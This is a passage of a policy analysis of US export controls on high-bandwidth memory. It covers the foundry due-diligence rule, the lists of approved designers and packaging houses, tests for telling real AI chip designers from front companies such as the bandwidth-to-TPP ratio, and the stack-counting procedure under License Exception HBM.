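For instance, a die of 100 square millimetres on a process that fits 30 million transistors per square millimetre counts as having 3 billion transistors. The formula tends to overstate the number because few designs fill every part of a die. A company whose result is close to the limit may instead estimate the number from the layout file with standard design software. It then adds up the counts for all the logic dies in the package made on 16/14-nanometre or finer processes.

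Ordinary DRAM dies do not count, however many a package contains. But some HBM4 base dies are now made on a logic process at TSMC. If that process is 16 nanometres or finer, those base dies would seem to count, and TSMC would have to rebut the presumption before shipping them to a memory maker.

### The approved companies

BIS first listed 33 designers and 24 packaging houses. The designers include Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD and Amazon, the four main buyers of HBM. If BIS used the same list for memory, most of the trade could continue as before.

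The list would still be a poor guide to who needs HBM. It also includes Boeing, Nokia, Realtek and the payments company Block, because BIS was choosing companies it trusted to describe their chips accurately, whether or not they made AI processors. The list of approved packaging companies includes TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE Technology Holding. Of the three HBM makers, Micron is an approved designer and Samsung is an approved packaging company, while SK hynix was on neither original list.

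BIS compiled the packaging list by identifying companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries that were already handling advanced logic chips. It then vetted each one with other agencies, using public and government information. Later applicants apply to the interagency End-User Review Committee, which also decides on other kinds of trusted-customer status. A company must meet two basic conditions: it cannot have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and it must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips or have "credible plans" to do so.

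The application covers the company's ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and ties to governments or armed forces. The applicant lists the advanced chips it expects to handle, with their performance and intended uses, and agrees to let American officials inspect its sites. The committee then considers factors such as:

- whether the applicant has worked only on appropriate end uses and complied with American export controls
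- whether it can guard against misuse and diversion
- which American and foreign companies it deals with
- how good its home country's export controls are

BIS sets no minimum sales and assigns no weights to these factors. A start-up that has not yet sold a chip could therefore be approved, but a front company with a few engineers and a plausible plan could apply on the same grounds. The inspections are a better safeguard than the paperwork because a working design team is harder to fake than a business plan. An approved company must also promptly report important changes, including a change of control, and BIS can suspend or revoke its status. A refused applicant may reapply, and the refusal creates no new licence requirement.

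### Vetting and reporting on authorised designers

BIS has not vetted authorised designers, so the foundry has to vet them. The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions in four groups. Seven check for signs that the company is not genuine, such as the lack of a website, an invalid address, or a claim to be large when public filings show few employees. Three compare its name, address and senior staff with government blacklists. Another three check for parents, subsidiaries, owners or other parties to the deal that are on a blacklist or are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

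The last eight questions concern the transaction. They cover, for example, an order too large for the customer, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, a refusal to discuss end users, and a price above the market rate. Every "yes" the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

A foundry using the form would catch a hastily set up shell company. The form would be much less useful against an established design firm such as Faraday, unless the foundry used the questions about end users to press for the client's name. No question covers the contents of the package, so a form for memory buyers would need to add one.

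Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form, which lists the designer's contact details and the name, model and quantity of each restricted or presumed-restricted chip it sold to that designer. It does not have to report on approved designers. BIS put the duty on foundries because few companies can make these chips, while many design or package them. The same argument applies even more strongly to HBM, which only three companies make.

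However, the reports would be of limited use for tracing memory because they list how many processors a foundry sold but not how many HBM stacks went into the packages. BIS could learn that a small designer had bought 10,000 dies without learning that it had also bought 60,000 stacks.

### A weak processor with valuable memory

The presumption would apply to the packages that Faraday allegedly shipped to China, because their processors came from a 16-nanometre process. If the die measured 100 square millimetres and had the density in the earlier example, it would count as 3 billion transistors, a tenth of the limit. An approved packaging house could truthfully attest to that number, which would rebut the presumption even if the package held six stacks of HBM.

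A much larger die would also pass. Nvidia's Tesla P100, for example, had about 15 billion transistors, half the limit. The presumption would not apply at all to a chip made on an older process, such as 28 nanometres with flat transistors.

The trusted-designer route would give the same result. Until April 2026, a Taiwanese firm such as Faraday could qualify as authorised if it had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agreed to the reporting. Its datasheet would accurately describe a processor far too weak to fall under 3A090.a. The rule works well against customers who lie about a chip's performance, as someone had to in Sophgo's case, but a memory smuggler can report it truthfully.

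Rebutting the presumption does not clear the package for China under every other rule. The exporter still has to decide whether processing is the package's "dominant function", and the foundry rule does not help with that. In both the foundry rule and the 2023 red flag, BIS used HBM only as a sign that the processor might be powerful. BIS did not account in either test for the possibility that the memory was the valuable part and the processor served only to package it.

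It is not entirely clear whether BIS's listing covers SPIL, which packaged the chips for Faraday. BIS listed ASE Technology Holding, the Taiwanese group that owns SPIL, but did not name SPIL or explain whether a listing extends to subsidiaries. This one probably does, because ASE Technology Holding's subsidiaries do the packaging and listing only the holding company would achieve little. BIS also listed "Mitsubishi Group", a family of companies, which suggests that it had whole groups in mind. A foundry that relied on SPIL's count would still want BIS to confirm that SPIL is covered.

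The answer would have made little difference for Faraday's packages, since another listed packaging company could have truthfully given the same count. Some of the alleged shipments also took place before companies had to comply with the rule on 31 January 2025, as SemiAnalysis had privately disclosed the trade in late January.

### The doubt over enforcement

For more than a year, it was unclear whether the rule still had any force outside the countries that already faced restrictions. The presumption that a die belongs in 3A090.a matters for a shipment to Taiwan only if 3A090.a chips need a licence for Taiwan. They needed one under the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce its worldwide controls, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department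 Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not said that it was dropping the foundry rule, and there was a reasonable case that the rule survived. In a February 2025 correction, BIS had written that chips under the presumption needed licences worldwide from 31 January, the foundry rule's compliance date. This suggests that BIS saw the worldwide licence requirement as part of the foundry rule as well. But the requirement was in a paragraph that came from the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS later described its non-enforcement policy as covering that rule's newer destination-based requirements. A worldwide licence requirement sounds very much like one of them.

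The issue became public on 31 May 2026, when BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned companies outside China. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the guidance closed one loophole but left another. In his view, TSMC and other foundries no longer had to do the extra checks meant to ensure that they were not making high-end AI chips for Chinese front companies. Tom's Hardware states the criticism more cautiously, saying that BIS had failed to make clear whether it was enforcing those checks.

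Senators from both parties took up the complaint in June, according to the Miami Herald. BIS issued further guidance on 17 June, again without mentioning foundries. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, BIS first uploaded this guidance with "fdd-faqs" in the filename, then renamed the file without explanation. "FDD" usually stands for foundry due diligence. BIS may have drafted an answer on the foundry rule and withdrawn it, but the filename is weak evidence of this.

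In the letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar asked BIS to state that the rule remained in effect. The committee worried about unpackaged dies going to designers outside China that BIS had not approved. According to the letter, foundries had generally kept complying despite doubt about the rule's status. If so, the doubt may have had little practical effect at TSMC, but it made it harder for the government to punish a foundry that stopped complying. An HBM rule could avoid this problem by containing its own licence requirement instead of depending on another regulation that a later administration might abandon.

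Authorised status also became harder to keep. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has had to apply for approved status to count as authorised, and it loses authorised status 180 days after applying unless BIS has approved it by then. A company that applied on 13 April would have had until 10 October. Small designers therefore had 15 months of fairly easy access, after which their position depended on how fast BIS handled applications.

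### The November 2026 amendments

In its November 2026 rule, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the presumption, which ended most of the doubt. Holland & Knight reads the new rule as applying the licence requirement worldwide to chips from designers without either status, which would close the gap McGuire described.

It is less clear which designers can still use the transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the change gives designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption if they are in places that face a licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites BIS's explanation of the rule and reports that designers can no longer use the count if they or their ultimate parents are in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they are approved or authorised. Morrison Foerster also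 say that the effect depends on where the designer or its parent is located. Holland & Knight's summary does not distinguish between designers by location.

The narrower reading is probably right, because it follows BIS's own description. Both readings are bad for Israeli designers, who cannot become authorised and whose country is in group D:4. For a Taiwanese or South Korean designer whose 180 days have run out, the narrower reading still lets a foundry or approved packaging house clear the chip by counting transistors, while the broader one requires a licence.

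Companies reacted within days. TSMC is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also put shipments to some non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked their compliance. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars as well as data-centre chips. TSMC had not confirmed these holds.

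Some of the confusion may come from poor drafting. Tom's Hardware understood the new rule to mean that even a chip with under 30 billion transistors and no HBM might count as restricted. The version of the presumption that BIS published in February 2025 contains a passage that, taken literally, applies the presumption to packages "below 30 billion transistors", but a month earlier BIS had explained that it applied to packages exceeding the limit. If the passage is still there, BIS could correct it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

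이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS has sharply cut back the "fast track" that let chip companies use approved packaging houses to process orders from designers in third countries quickly. BIS did this to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad. The change is expected to affect Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging houses.

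The amendments do less about memory. BIS has restricted who may rely on the transistor count, but a designer in Taiwan or South Korea with no Chinese parent can probably still use it to clear a weak processor that carries HBM. TSMC appears to have gone further with its Chinese customers. The Straits Times reports that TSMC will mostly limit them to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which the presumption does not normally cover, and will not let them use HBM or advanced packaging. These limits would not stop a front company that TSMC believed to be Taiwanese or Korean.

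## How a seller could tell a real AI chip designer from a front company

Even a front company may truthfully say that it designs chips, so a memory maker needs evidence that is harder to fake than a website or a business licence. It makes sense to check the buyer's identity first, because this is easy and catches careless front companies, and then to examine the product and the order. Checking the order is the step that differs most from checks on sales of finished AI chips, because the seller can compare the memory ordered with the processor it will supply data to.

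### Who the buyer is

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, already gives sellers of finished AI chips 11 red flags and seven checks for vetting customers. It covers the processors in entry 3A090.a and the servers that contain them, but not loose HBM. The checks are only advice, and most have an obvious equivalent for memory.

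| BIS's advice for AI chips | Equivalent for HBM |
|---|---|
| Look harder at customers that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or whose purchases jumped afterwards | The same, counting from December 2024 |
| Find the headquarters and ultimate parent, and treat a refusal to disclose them as a red flag | No change needed |
| Ask new customers for a business licence and a signed statement of end use | Add the processor's name and specifications |
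| Get the address where the chips will run | Get the packaging house's address and the end customer's name |
| Confirm that the data centre has enough power, cooling and space | Confirm that the buyer has enough processors and packaging capacity |

The warning signs based on dates apply less well to HBM sales than the others do. BIS treats October 2022, when its AI chip controls began, as a dividing line because a customer that appeared later may have been set up to evade them. A recent founding date is a reason for a memory maker to look further, but many honest AI chip start-ups are also young. A jump in purchases since December 2024 is very weak evidence of a front company, because almost every HBM buyer has ordered more since then.

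At this stage, a seller should put most of its effort into finding out who owns the buyer. C4ADS, an American non-profit, studied how Nvidia chips reach China and found that shell companies with hidden owners were the largest category, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that exporters mostly collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts, and only sometimes check these details against business registries.

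For high-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald propose "enhanced" know-your-customer checks. The exporter or an outside auditor would establish who really owns the company and in what proportions, and who its directors and main shareholders are. They would also screen the customer against five American restriction lists, resolve any red flags and file a signed form with BIS. Commercial platforms that search company filings could carry out many of these checks. The method would need almost no changes for HBM, but it would have the same main weakness, because a platform with old or incomplete data will miss a well-hidden owner. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get around it. The rating is their own judgement, which they have not tested.

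A memory maker should check a buyer's managers and engineers as well as its shareholders. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the standing list of red flags for all exports, includes a new customer that shares senior managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List, the main American blacklist. It also lists a new customer that wants something the supplier designed or modified for a company now on the Entity List. The second sign would be strong for custom memory but weak for standard HBM3E, which many firms want for legitimate reasons.

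A distributor's order raises a different problem, because the distributor will not use the memory itself. The supplement treats an unknown final user as a red flag, especially for products whose maker would normally know the user, and gives advanced computing items as an example. A distributor of HBM such as CoAsia should therefore have to name both the design firm and that firm's client. If the seller learns that the buyer is concealing a blacklisted company's involvement, it has to stop the sale. BIS (2022) told foundries in this position to either refuse the order or submit what they know as a licence application.

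BIS has been asking more of exporters in general. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the customer checks in the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips as continuing a year-long trend. But identity checks have no Chinese parent company to find if a private person in South Korea or Taiwan owns the front company outright and has no blacklisted partners.

### Whether there is a real product

A real chip project leaves records with companies the designer does not control. The foundry has a contract and a wafer schedule, the packaging house has a booking and a package drawing, and the end customer has an order or at least samples. A memory maker should confirm these records with each company directly, because a front company can forge a foundry contract far more easily than it can get TSMC to vouch for one. The designer would first have to waive some confidentiality.

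What the seller can fairly expect depends on how far the project has got.

| Stage | Evidence a real designer should have | HBM it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulations, an HBM interface for the processor, talks with a foundry | None, or non-working stacks for packaging trials |
| First chips | Measured speed of the processor and memory together | Tens or hundreds of stacks |
| Volume production | Customer orders, a wafer schedule, packaging bookings | Thousands of stacks or more |

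A seller could help a start-up without trusting it much by supplying memory in stages. A sample order of 200 stacks is enough for 100 chips with two stacks each. If the buyer diverted all of them and sold them at the reported Chinese price of $4,000 each, it would take in $800,000, which would hardly cover the cost of designing a modern processor. The seller needs much better evidence before it sells in volume, and by then a real designer will have working chips and customers who have tried them.

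Independent test results are better than a demonstration on the designer's premises. BIS recommends that chip sellers visit data centres or send independent auditors, but inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas, with labels and serial-number stickers attached, of servers that had already gone to China, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A memory maker can avoid most of this risk by asking for a finished sample and testing it in its own laboratory.

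The sample would also show how firmly the memory is attached. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS warn chipmakers, packaging houses and other vendors about orders for packages with easily removable HBM. Packaging houses normally fill the gap under a stack with resin to protect the joints, which also makes the memory harder to remove. A designer would need a good reason to ask them to leave out the resin.

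Technical conversations can also help a seller spot a front company. BIS's standing list of red flags includes a customer that does not understand a product's performance but still wants it, and one that declines routine installation, training or maintenance. HBM is difficult to integrate, so a seller should be suspicious of a new designer that wants 100,000 stacks but has no questions for the memory maker's engineers.

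Custom memory reduces the need for these checks. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes the custom base dies that come with HBM4 and plans by Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI to use custom HBM. A memory maker that has spent months fitting a base die to a buyer's processor will know whether the processor exists. The risk is greater with standard stacks such as HBM3E, which a buyer can use or resell without working with the memory maker on a design.

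For finished AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the customer's declared use with its line of business. They rate this check "low", meaning that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. Almost any company can claim to need computing power for AI. The same check should work better for HBM, because a stack is useless without a processor that has a matching interface and a contractor that can join the two. Few companies can claim to have both, and the seller can check the claim with the suppliers.

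### Why a weak processor is the warning sign

American chip controls normally tighten as a processor's total processing performance (TPP) rises. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore has a TPP of 4,800.

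To a seller of memory, a powerful processor is reassuring because it needs fast memory to work well and because the finished chip will face its own export controls. A slow processor with expensive memory is suspicious because the processor may be there only to get the memory past the export control entry for HBM.

The simplest way to express the mismatch is to divide the memory's speed by the processor's:

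bandwidth ratio = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ TPP

Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B300 at a peak of 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000 and a ratio of bandwidth to TPP of about 0.15. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, for a ratio of 0.5. Both are real AI chips, so a ratio between 0.15 and 0.5 gives a seller no cause for alarm.

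Memory's share of the component cost offers a second comparison:

memory share = cost of the HBM ÷ cost of the HBM, processor and packaging

Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put memory at about 50% of the total cost of an Nvidia H100 in 2024, and making the processor and advanced packaging at another 40%. Epoch AI estimated that memory made up 63% of the cost of the big four designers' AI chips in late 2025. This measure is flawed because it changes with the price of memory. The research firm TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to newer generations, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). If other costs stayed the same, this rise would increase memory's share from 63% to 79%. A fixed limit of 75% would then flag ordinary AI chips, so a seller would have to update the limit regularly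 or rely mainly on the bandwidth ratio.

Neither figure reveals whether the buyer is ordering too much. For that, the seller needs the production plan:

stacks needed = (chips planned ÷ share that survive packaging) × stacks per chip + spares − stacks in stock

BIS already applies this sort of arithmetic to military equipment. One of its red flags is an order for enough parts to service 100 items when the supplier knows the destination country has only two. With HBM, the seller should also check that the generation is right for the processor's interface and that the stacks fit. Each stack covers about 110 square millimetres and has to sit against the edge of the processor, so a processor 10 millimetres square has room for roughly one on each side, and a claim that it carries eight would not be credible.

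### An order for 100,000 stacks

Suppose a design firm founded in 2025 orders 100,000 HBM3E stacks. The firm says the memory is for a server processor that performs 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second and carries two stacks. The processor's TPP is 20 × 8 = 160, a tenth of the lowest threshold in entry 3A090.

The order is enough for 50,000 chips, or slightly fewer after packaging losses. If its stacks are like those in the B300, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E in eight stacks according to IBTimes UK, each holds 36 gigabytes, or 288 gigabits. The Tribune puts Samsung's HBM3E price at about $1.50 per gigabit in October 2026, or $432 a stack and $43.2 million for the order. Prices PC Gamer reported in February imply $540 to $580 a stack, or $54 million to $58 million in total. At $4,000 a stack in Shenzhen, the same memory would sell for $400 million, although so large a quantity would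 probably push the price down.

| | Invented chip | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stacks per chip | 2 | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| TPP | 160 | 54,000 |
| Bandwidth ratio (GB/s per unit of TPP) | 12.5 | 0.15 |
| Memory cost per chip at $432 a stack | $864 | $3,456 |
| Chips that 100,000 stacks would supply | 50,000 | 12,500 |

The firm is buying about 84 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of processing as Nvidia does. Its server chip is also slow, performing half the minimum of 40 trillion operations per second that Microsoft requires of the AI unit in a Copilot+ laptop.

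Huawei's choices make the order look even odder. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR, which shares its processor with the 950DT, uses cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s. Huawei had little HBM and saved it for the 950DT, which needed the speed most. If Huawei could do without HBM on a processor 50 times as fast as the one in the example, the firm placing the order should have to explain why it needs HBM.

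Memory's share of the cost is also suspicious. Suppose the foundry charges $5,000 a wafer and gets 500 good processors from each, so each processor costs $10. If packaging and testing add $100 per chip, the components cost $974 per chip, and memory accounts for 89% of that. To break even on components alone, the firm would need customers willing to pay a total of $48.7 million for processors slower than a laptop's AI unit. A seller could ask the firm who those customers are.

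Comparing a buyer's wafer order with its memory order might not expose a front company. Fifty thousand processors take 100 wafers, so a firm that has ordered only four has bought memory for chips it will never make. But 100 wafers would cost just $500,000, about 1% of the price of the memory, and a smuggler would readily pay that to make the orders match. The test is more useful against a real designer that buys too much memory than against a front that is prepared to throw its processors away.

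The size of the order would not attract attention by itself either. At $43.2 million, it would be a little over 1% of the roughly $3.2 billion of HBM that went to buyers outside the big four in 2025. The firm could also split the order between SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, so that each received a much smaller one. Splitting it would not change the bandwidth ratio, which is the same for one chip as for 50,000.

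### Honest buyers who would fail

HBM has always had uses outside AI. The first product to use it was a graphics processor that AMD sold mainly for video games in 2015, as AI Frontiers notes. Several kinds of specialised chip use HBM today, and their makers could not buy it under a rule that allowed sales only to makers of high-end AI chips. Some of these specialised chips have bandwidth ratios well above those of AI chips.

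| Product | What it is | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate TPP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | AI chip | 8,000 | 54,000 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | AI chip | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| AMD Alveo U280 | Card with a programmable chip | 460 | 196 | 2.3 |
| Fujitsu A64FX | Scientific processor | 1,024 | 216 | 4.7 |
| Invented example | Slow server processor | 2,000 | 160 | 12.5 |

Fujitsu designed the A64FX for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Weather models and similar programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory, so a scientific processor can make good use of high bandwidth without scoring highly on a performance measure meant for AI. The A64FX's ratio of bandwidth to performance is 32 times that of the B300, though Fujitsu is clearly not a front company. A limit of 1, twice the ratio of the Ascend 950DT, would flag both the A64FX and the Alveo. A limit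 of 10 would allow both, but a smuggler could then pass by making the processor in the example only 25% faster.

Network chips don't fit the measure. Broadcom's Jericho2, which goes into large routers, uses HBM to hold data packets while they wait for a free link. It does hardly any of the arithmetic that TPP counts, so its ratio would be enormous and meaningless. Comparing its memory bandwidth with the speed of its network ports would be more useful. A router that writes every packet to memory once and reads it back once needs memory bandwidth of at most twice its port speed. Ports with a combined speed of 4.8 terabits per second, or 600 GB/s, could justify up to 1,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

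Among legitimate designs, a chip built only to run language models is the hardest to tell from a front company's. For each word it produces, such a chip does one multiplication and one addition per user with every parameter it reads from memory. Whatever the bit length, it needs a TPP of 16 per user for every 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth to process parameters as fast as it reads them. The processor in the example has a TPP of 160 and a bandwidth of 2,000 GB/s, so it could do this for up to five users at once. The B300 could do it for about 420. This calculation ignores some other data that the chip has to read, but it shows that the firm could defend its design as a chip for a few users who want very fast answers.

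That defence could be true, and it is easy to test. A firm with such a chip would have measured how many words per second it produces and would know which customers will pay for an expensive chip that serves five people. If the ratio is high, the seller should ask for this evidence and refuse the order only if the firm doesn't provide it.

Refusing every firm that a test flags as a possible front would be a mistake. If honest buyers far outnumber fronts, even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly honest firms. Suppose memory makers receive orders from 200 unfamiliar firms, ten of which are fronts. A test that catches 80% of the fronts but wrongly flags 10% of the honest firms would flag eight fronts and 19 honest firms.

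CSIS points out that the foundry rule can already delay harmless chips in a similar way when nobody reliable will attest to their performance. With memory, start-ups face the greatest risk of such delays because they have no track record and cannot establish one without HBM.

### Fronts that would pass

A smuggler who knew about the bandwidth ratio would want a faster processor. With two HBM3E stacks, a limit of 1 on the ratio would require a TPP of at least 2,000, more than 12 times that of the processor in the example. Such a processor would cost more to design and could also need an export licence. Under entry 3A090, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a licence for China if its modern logic dies cover less than 625 square millimetres, because it then has at least 3.2 units of TPP per square millimetre. A smaller front company that made its processor fast enough to satisfy the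 memory maker would therefore lose the loophole it had hoped to use.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside the two processor entries if their TPP is below 4,800. The front could therefore avoid this problem by saying that its chip was for factory equipment or medical scanners. But it would then have to name a manufacturer of such equipment that was ready to pay for HBM, and the memory maker could call that manufacturer.

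Lying about the processor's speed would cost a front company less than improving it. The export rules help the memory maker here, because BIS's text in the Federal Register (2024) bases TPP on the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its literature. A front company that advertised a TPP of 2,000 in a brochure could make its own package subject to export controls, even if the real processor were much slower. It might instead give the memory maker a high figure in private and the foundry a low one. Catching that lie would require comparing the two figures, so the memory maker has good reason to ask the foundry which figure it received.

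A smuggler could also buy a real company. Avellar and Grunewald warn that sophisticated actors may establish or acquire a front whose stated business justifies its purchases. A struggling chip designer in Taiwan or South Korea would come with years of trading history, a foundry account, working products and engineers who can answer technical questions, so it would pass nearly every check. The warning signs would be new owners, a first order for HBM, and a new product with no connection to the old customers. A seller should repeat the whole vetting after a change of control.

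None of these checks would catch a genuine designer that later sells its leftover memory.

### An approved-buyer list or a risk score

A government could apply these criteria by listing approved buyers, as BIS has done for chip designers under the foundry rule, or by telling sellers to score each customer for risk.

| Buyer | Approved-buyer list | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI chip designer | Passes | Passes |
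| Maker of scientific or network chips | Fails if the list is only for AI chips | Passes if customers confirm the product |
| Start-up with no finished chip | Waits for approval | Can get samples |
| Cheaply built front | Fails | Fails |
| Front that bought an established designer | Passes if the designer was listed and nobody noticed the sale | May pass |

A government list of approved buyers is easy to follow. The salesperson looks up the name and doesn't have to assess bandwidth ratios, and a memory maker with unsold stock cannot rationalize accepting a doubtful customer. Officials can also use intelligence that no company has. But their information becomes outdated, and sellers are less likely to question a listed firm's individual orders. If a listed network company orders ten times its usual amount of HBM, the seller should still ask why.

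A score can take account of each order, but if every favourable answer earns one point, a front can make up for a suspicious processor with a good website, a business licence, a company email domain and a rented office. Points should reflect how hard the evidence is to fake. A foundry's direct confirmation should count for far more than a website, and no number of points should make up for a refusal to name the end customer.

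A score also depends on the honesty of the company that calculates it. The three memory makers could score the same customer differently, and the customer would buy from the most lenient one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest independent audits of exporters' customer checks, triggered when a customer buys more than a set number of chips in a year. For HBM, the trigger would be the number of stacks bought from all three makers combined, so that a customer could not avoid an audit by splitting its order. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

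A seller should probably use a list for the established designers and a score for everyone else. The four main buyers take most of the supply, and checking in detail that they are real would waste time. An unfamiliar firm would get samples once its ownership was clear and its design looked plausible. It would get larger quantities only after the seller had tested a finished chip and spoken to the foundry and the customers. If the bandwidth ratio was still unexplained, the seller should pass the case to BIS, which can compare the firm's account with reports from foundries and other memory makers.

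## Counting the memory from sale to finished chip

A chip designer that passes every check may never handle the memory it buys. The memory maker usually ships the stacks to a packaging house, which joins them to a processor and ships the combined product. Stacks can go missing there even if the designer is honest, for instance if an employee sells a few hundred and records them as scrap. To detect this, the memory maker has to compare the number of stacks it shipped with the number in the finished chips.

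American law already requires this comparison for a small part of the trade. Section 740.25 of the EAR, BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, lets a seller send some older memory to packaging sites in China and other D:5 countries without applying for a licence if it follows a set procedure.

### The procedure in License Exception HBM

Only sellers with headquarters in the United States or a group A:5 country, and no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, may use the exception. All three HBM makers qualify. The seller must:

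1. Confirm that the memory's bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. (The licence requirement starts above 2.)
2. Sell directly to the designer of the finished chip, not to a distributor.
3. Ship directly to the packaging site. The only middlemen allowed are freight forwarders and customs agents that the site has hired.
4. Avoid any packaging plant in Macau or a D:5 country that also makes advanced-node chips.
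5. Make sure that the memory went into the designer's chips.

How the seller meets the last condition depends on who owns the packaging site. Groups A:5 and A:6 together include South Korea and Taiwan.

| | Site owned by a US, A:5 or A:6 company | Any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Written confirmation that the site packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer | The site returns the finished chips to the seller, which sends them on |
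| Count of stacks | Not required | Seller compares stacks shipped with stacks in the chips |
| Finished chip | Below the 3A090 thresholds, with a temporary exemption | Below the 3A090.a and .b thresholds |

The temporary exemption comes from a general licence that expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Unless BIS renews the licence, the exception will then cover only weak processors at either kind of site.

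BIS distrusts distributors because they make diversion easier. It explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) that direct purchase forces the seller to know who the designer is. CoAsia's alleged sale to Faraday would have failed this direct-purchase condition if the exception had applied. But if Faraday had bought directly from Samsung, the condition would not have required Faraday to name its client.

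The return of finished chips is stronger proof than a written confirmation from a trusted site. BIS (2024) told exporters that the return lets them confirm that nobody has diverted the memory. The written confirmation need not include any number, so a site could truthfully confirm that it had packaged a shipment without mentioning missing stacks. The confirmation also goes to "the producer of the chips", which could mean the memory maker or the foundry that made the processor. If it goes only to the foundry, the memory maker learns nothing from it.

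Where the seller does have to count, a gap of more than 1% is a red flag. The seller must resolve it before sending the finished chips to the designer, and before shipping any more controlled HBM to that designer or packaging site. If it can't, it has 60 days from identifying the gap to report to BIS. The report gives the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the designer, the packaging site, the end use and the steps the seller has taken. The regulation doesn't lift this freeze on shipments once the seller has reported. The freeze is probably a stronger incentive than the report, because the seller has to hold the designer's chips until someone explains the gap.

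A smuggler could still delay the count, because the regulation sets no deadline for returning the chips. As long as a packaging site says it is still working on an order, there is no discrepancy to start the 60-day period.

The exception covers very little of today's memory. The original HBM2 of 2016 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 256 GB/s and a stack area of about 92 square millimetres, or 2.8 GB/s per square millimetre. HBM2E has a density of about 4.2 at its full speed of 3.6 gigabits per second per line, and would have to run below 2.9 to qualify. HBM3E has a density of about 11. At their usual speeds, neither the HBM2E in the Faraday allegations nor the HBM3E reported in 2026 would qualify. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. The exception appears to have survived the November 2026 rule, since Holland & Knight does not list it among those removed.

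### Ten thousand stacks and ordinary scrap

Suppose a memory maker ships 10,000 stacks for a chip that carries four. The packaging house finds 40 damaged on arrival and sends them back. It builds 2,490 packages from the rest, and 70 of them fail. The 2,420 good chips contain 9,680 stacks.

gap = (10,000 − 9,680) ÷ 10,000 = 3.2%

The gap is more than three times the 1% limit, even though nobody has stolen anything. To stay within the limit, the packaging house could lose no more than 100 stacks, which is the number in 25 packages.

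Chips with more memory would exceed the limit more often, because one bad joint can ruin a package and every stack in it. If each stack has a probability *p* of failing as the packaging house attaches it, and a chip carries *n* stacks, then:

share of stacks lost = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure rate of 0.5% per stack wastes 2.0% of the memory used in four-stack chips and 3.9% of the memory used in eight-stack chips. To keep the eight-stack loss within 1%, the packaging house could have no more than about one failure in every 800 attachments, even if the processors and interposers had no faults. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that nobody can repair a failed package.

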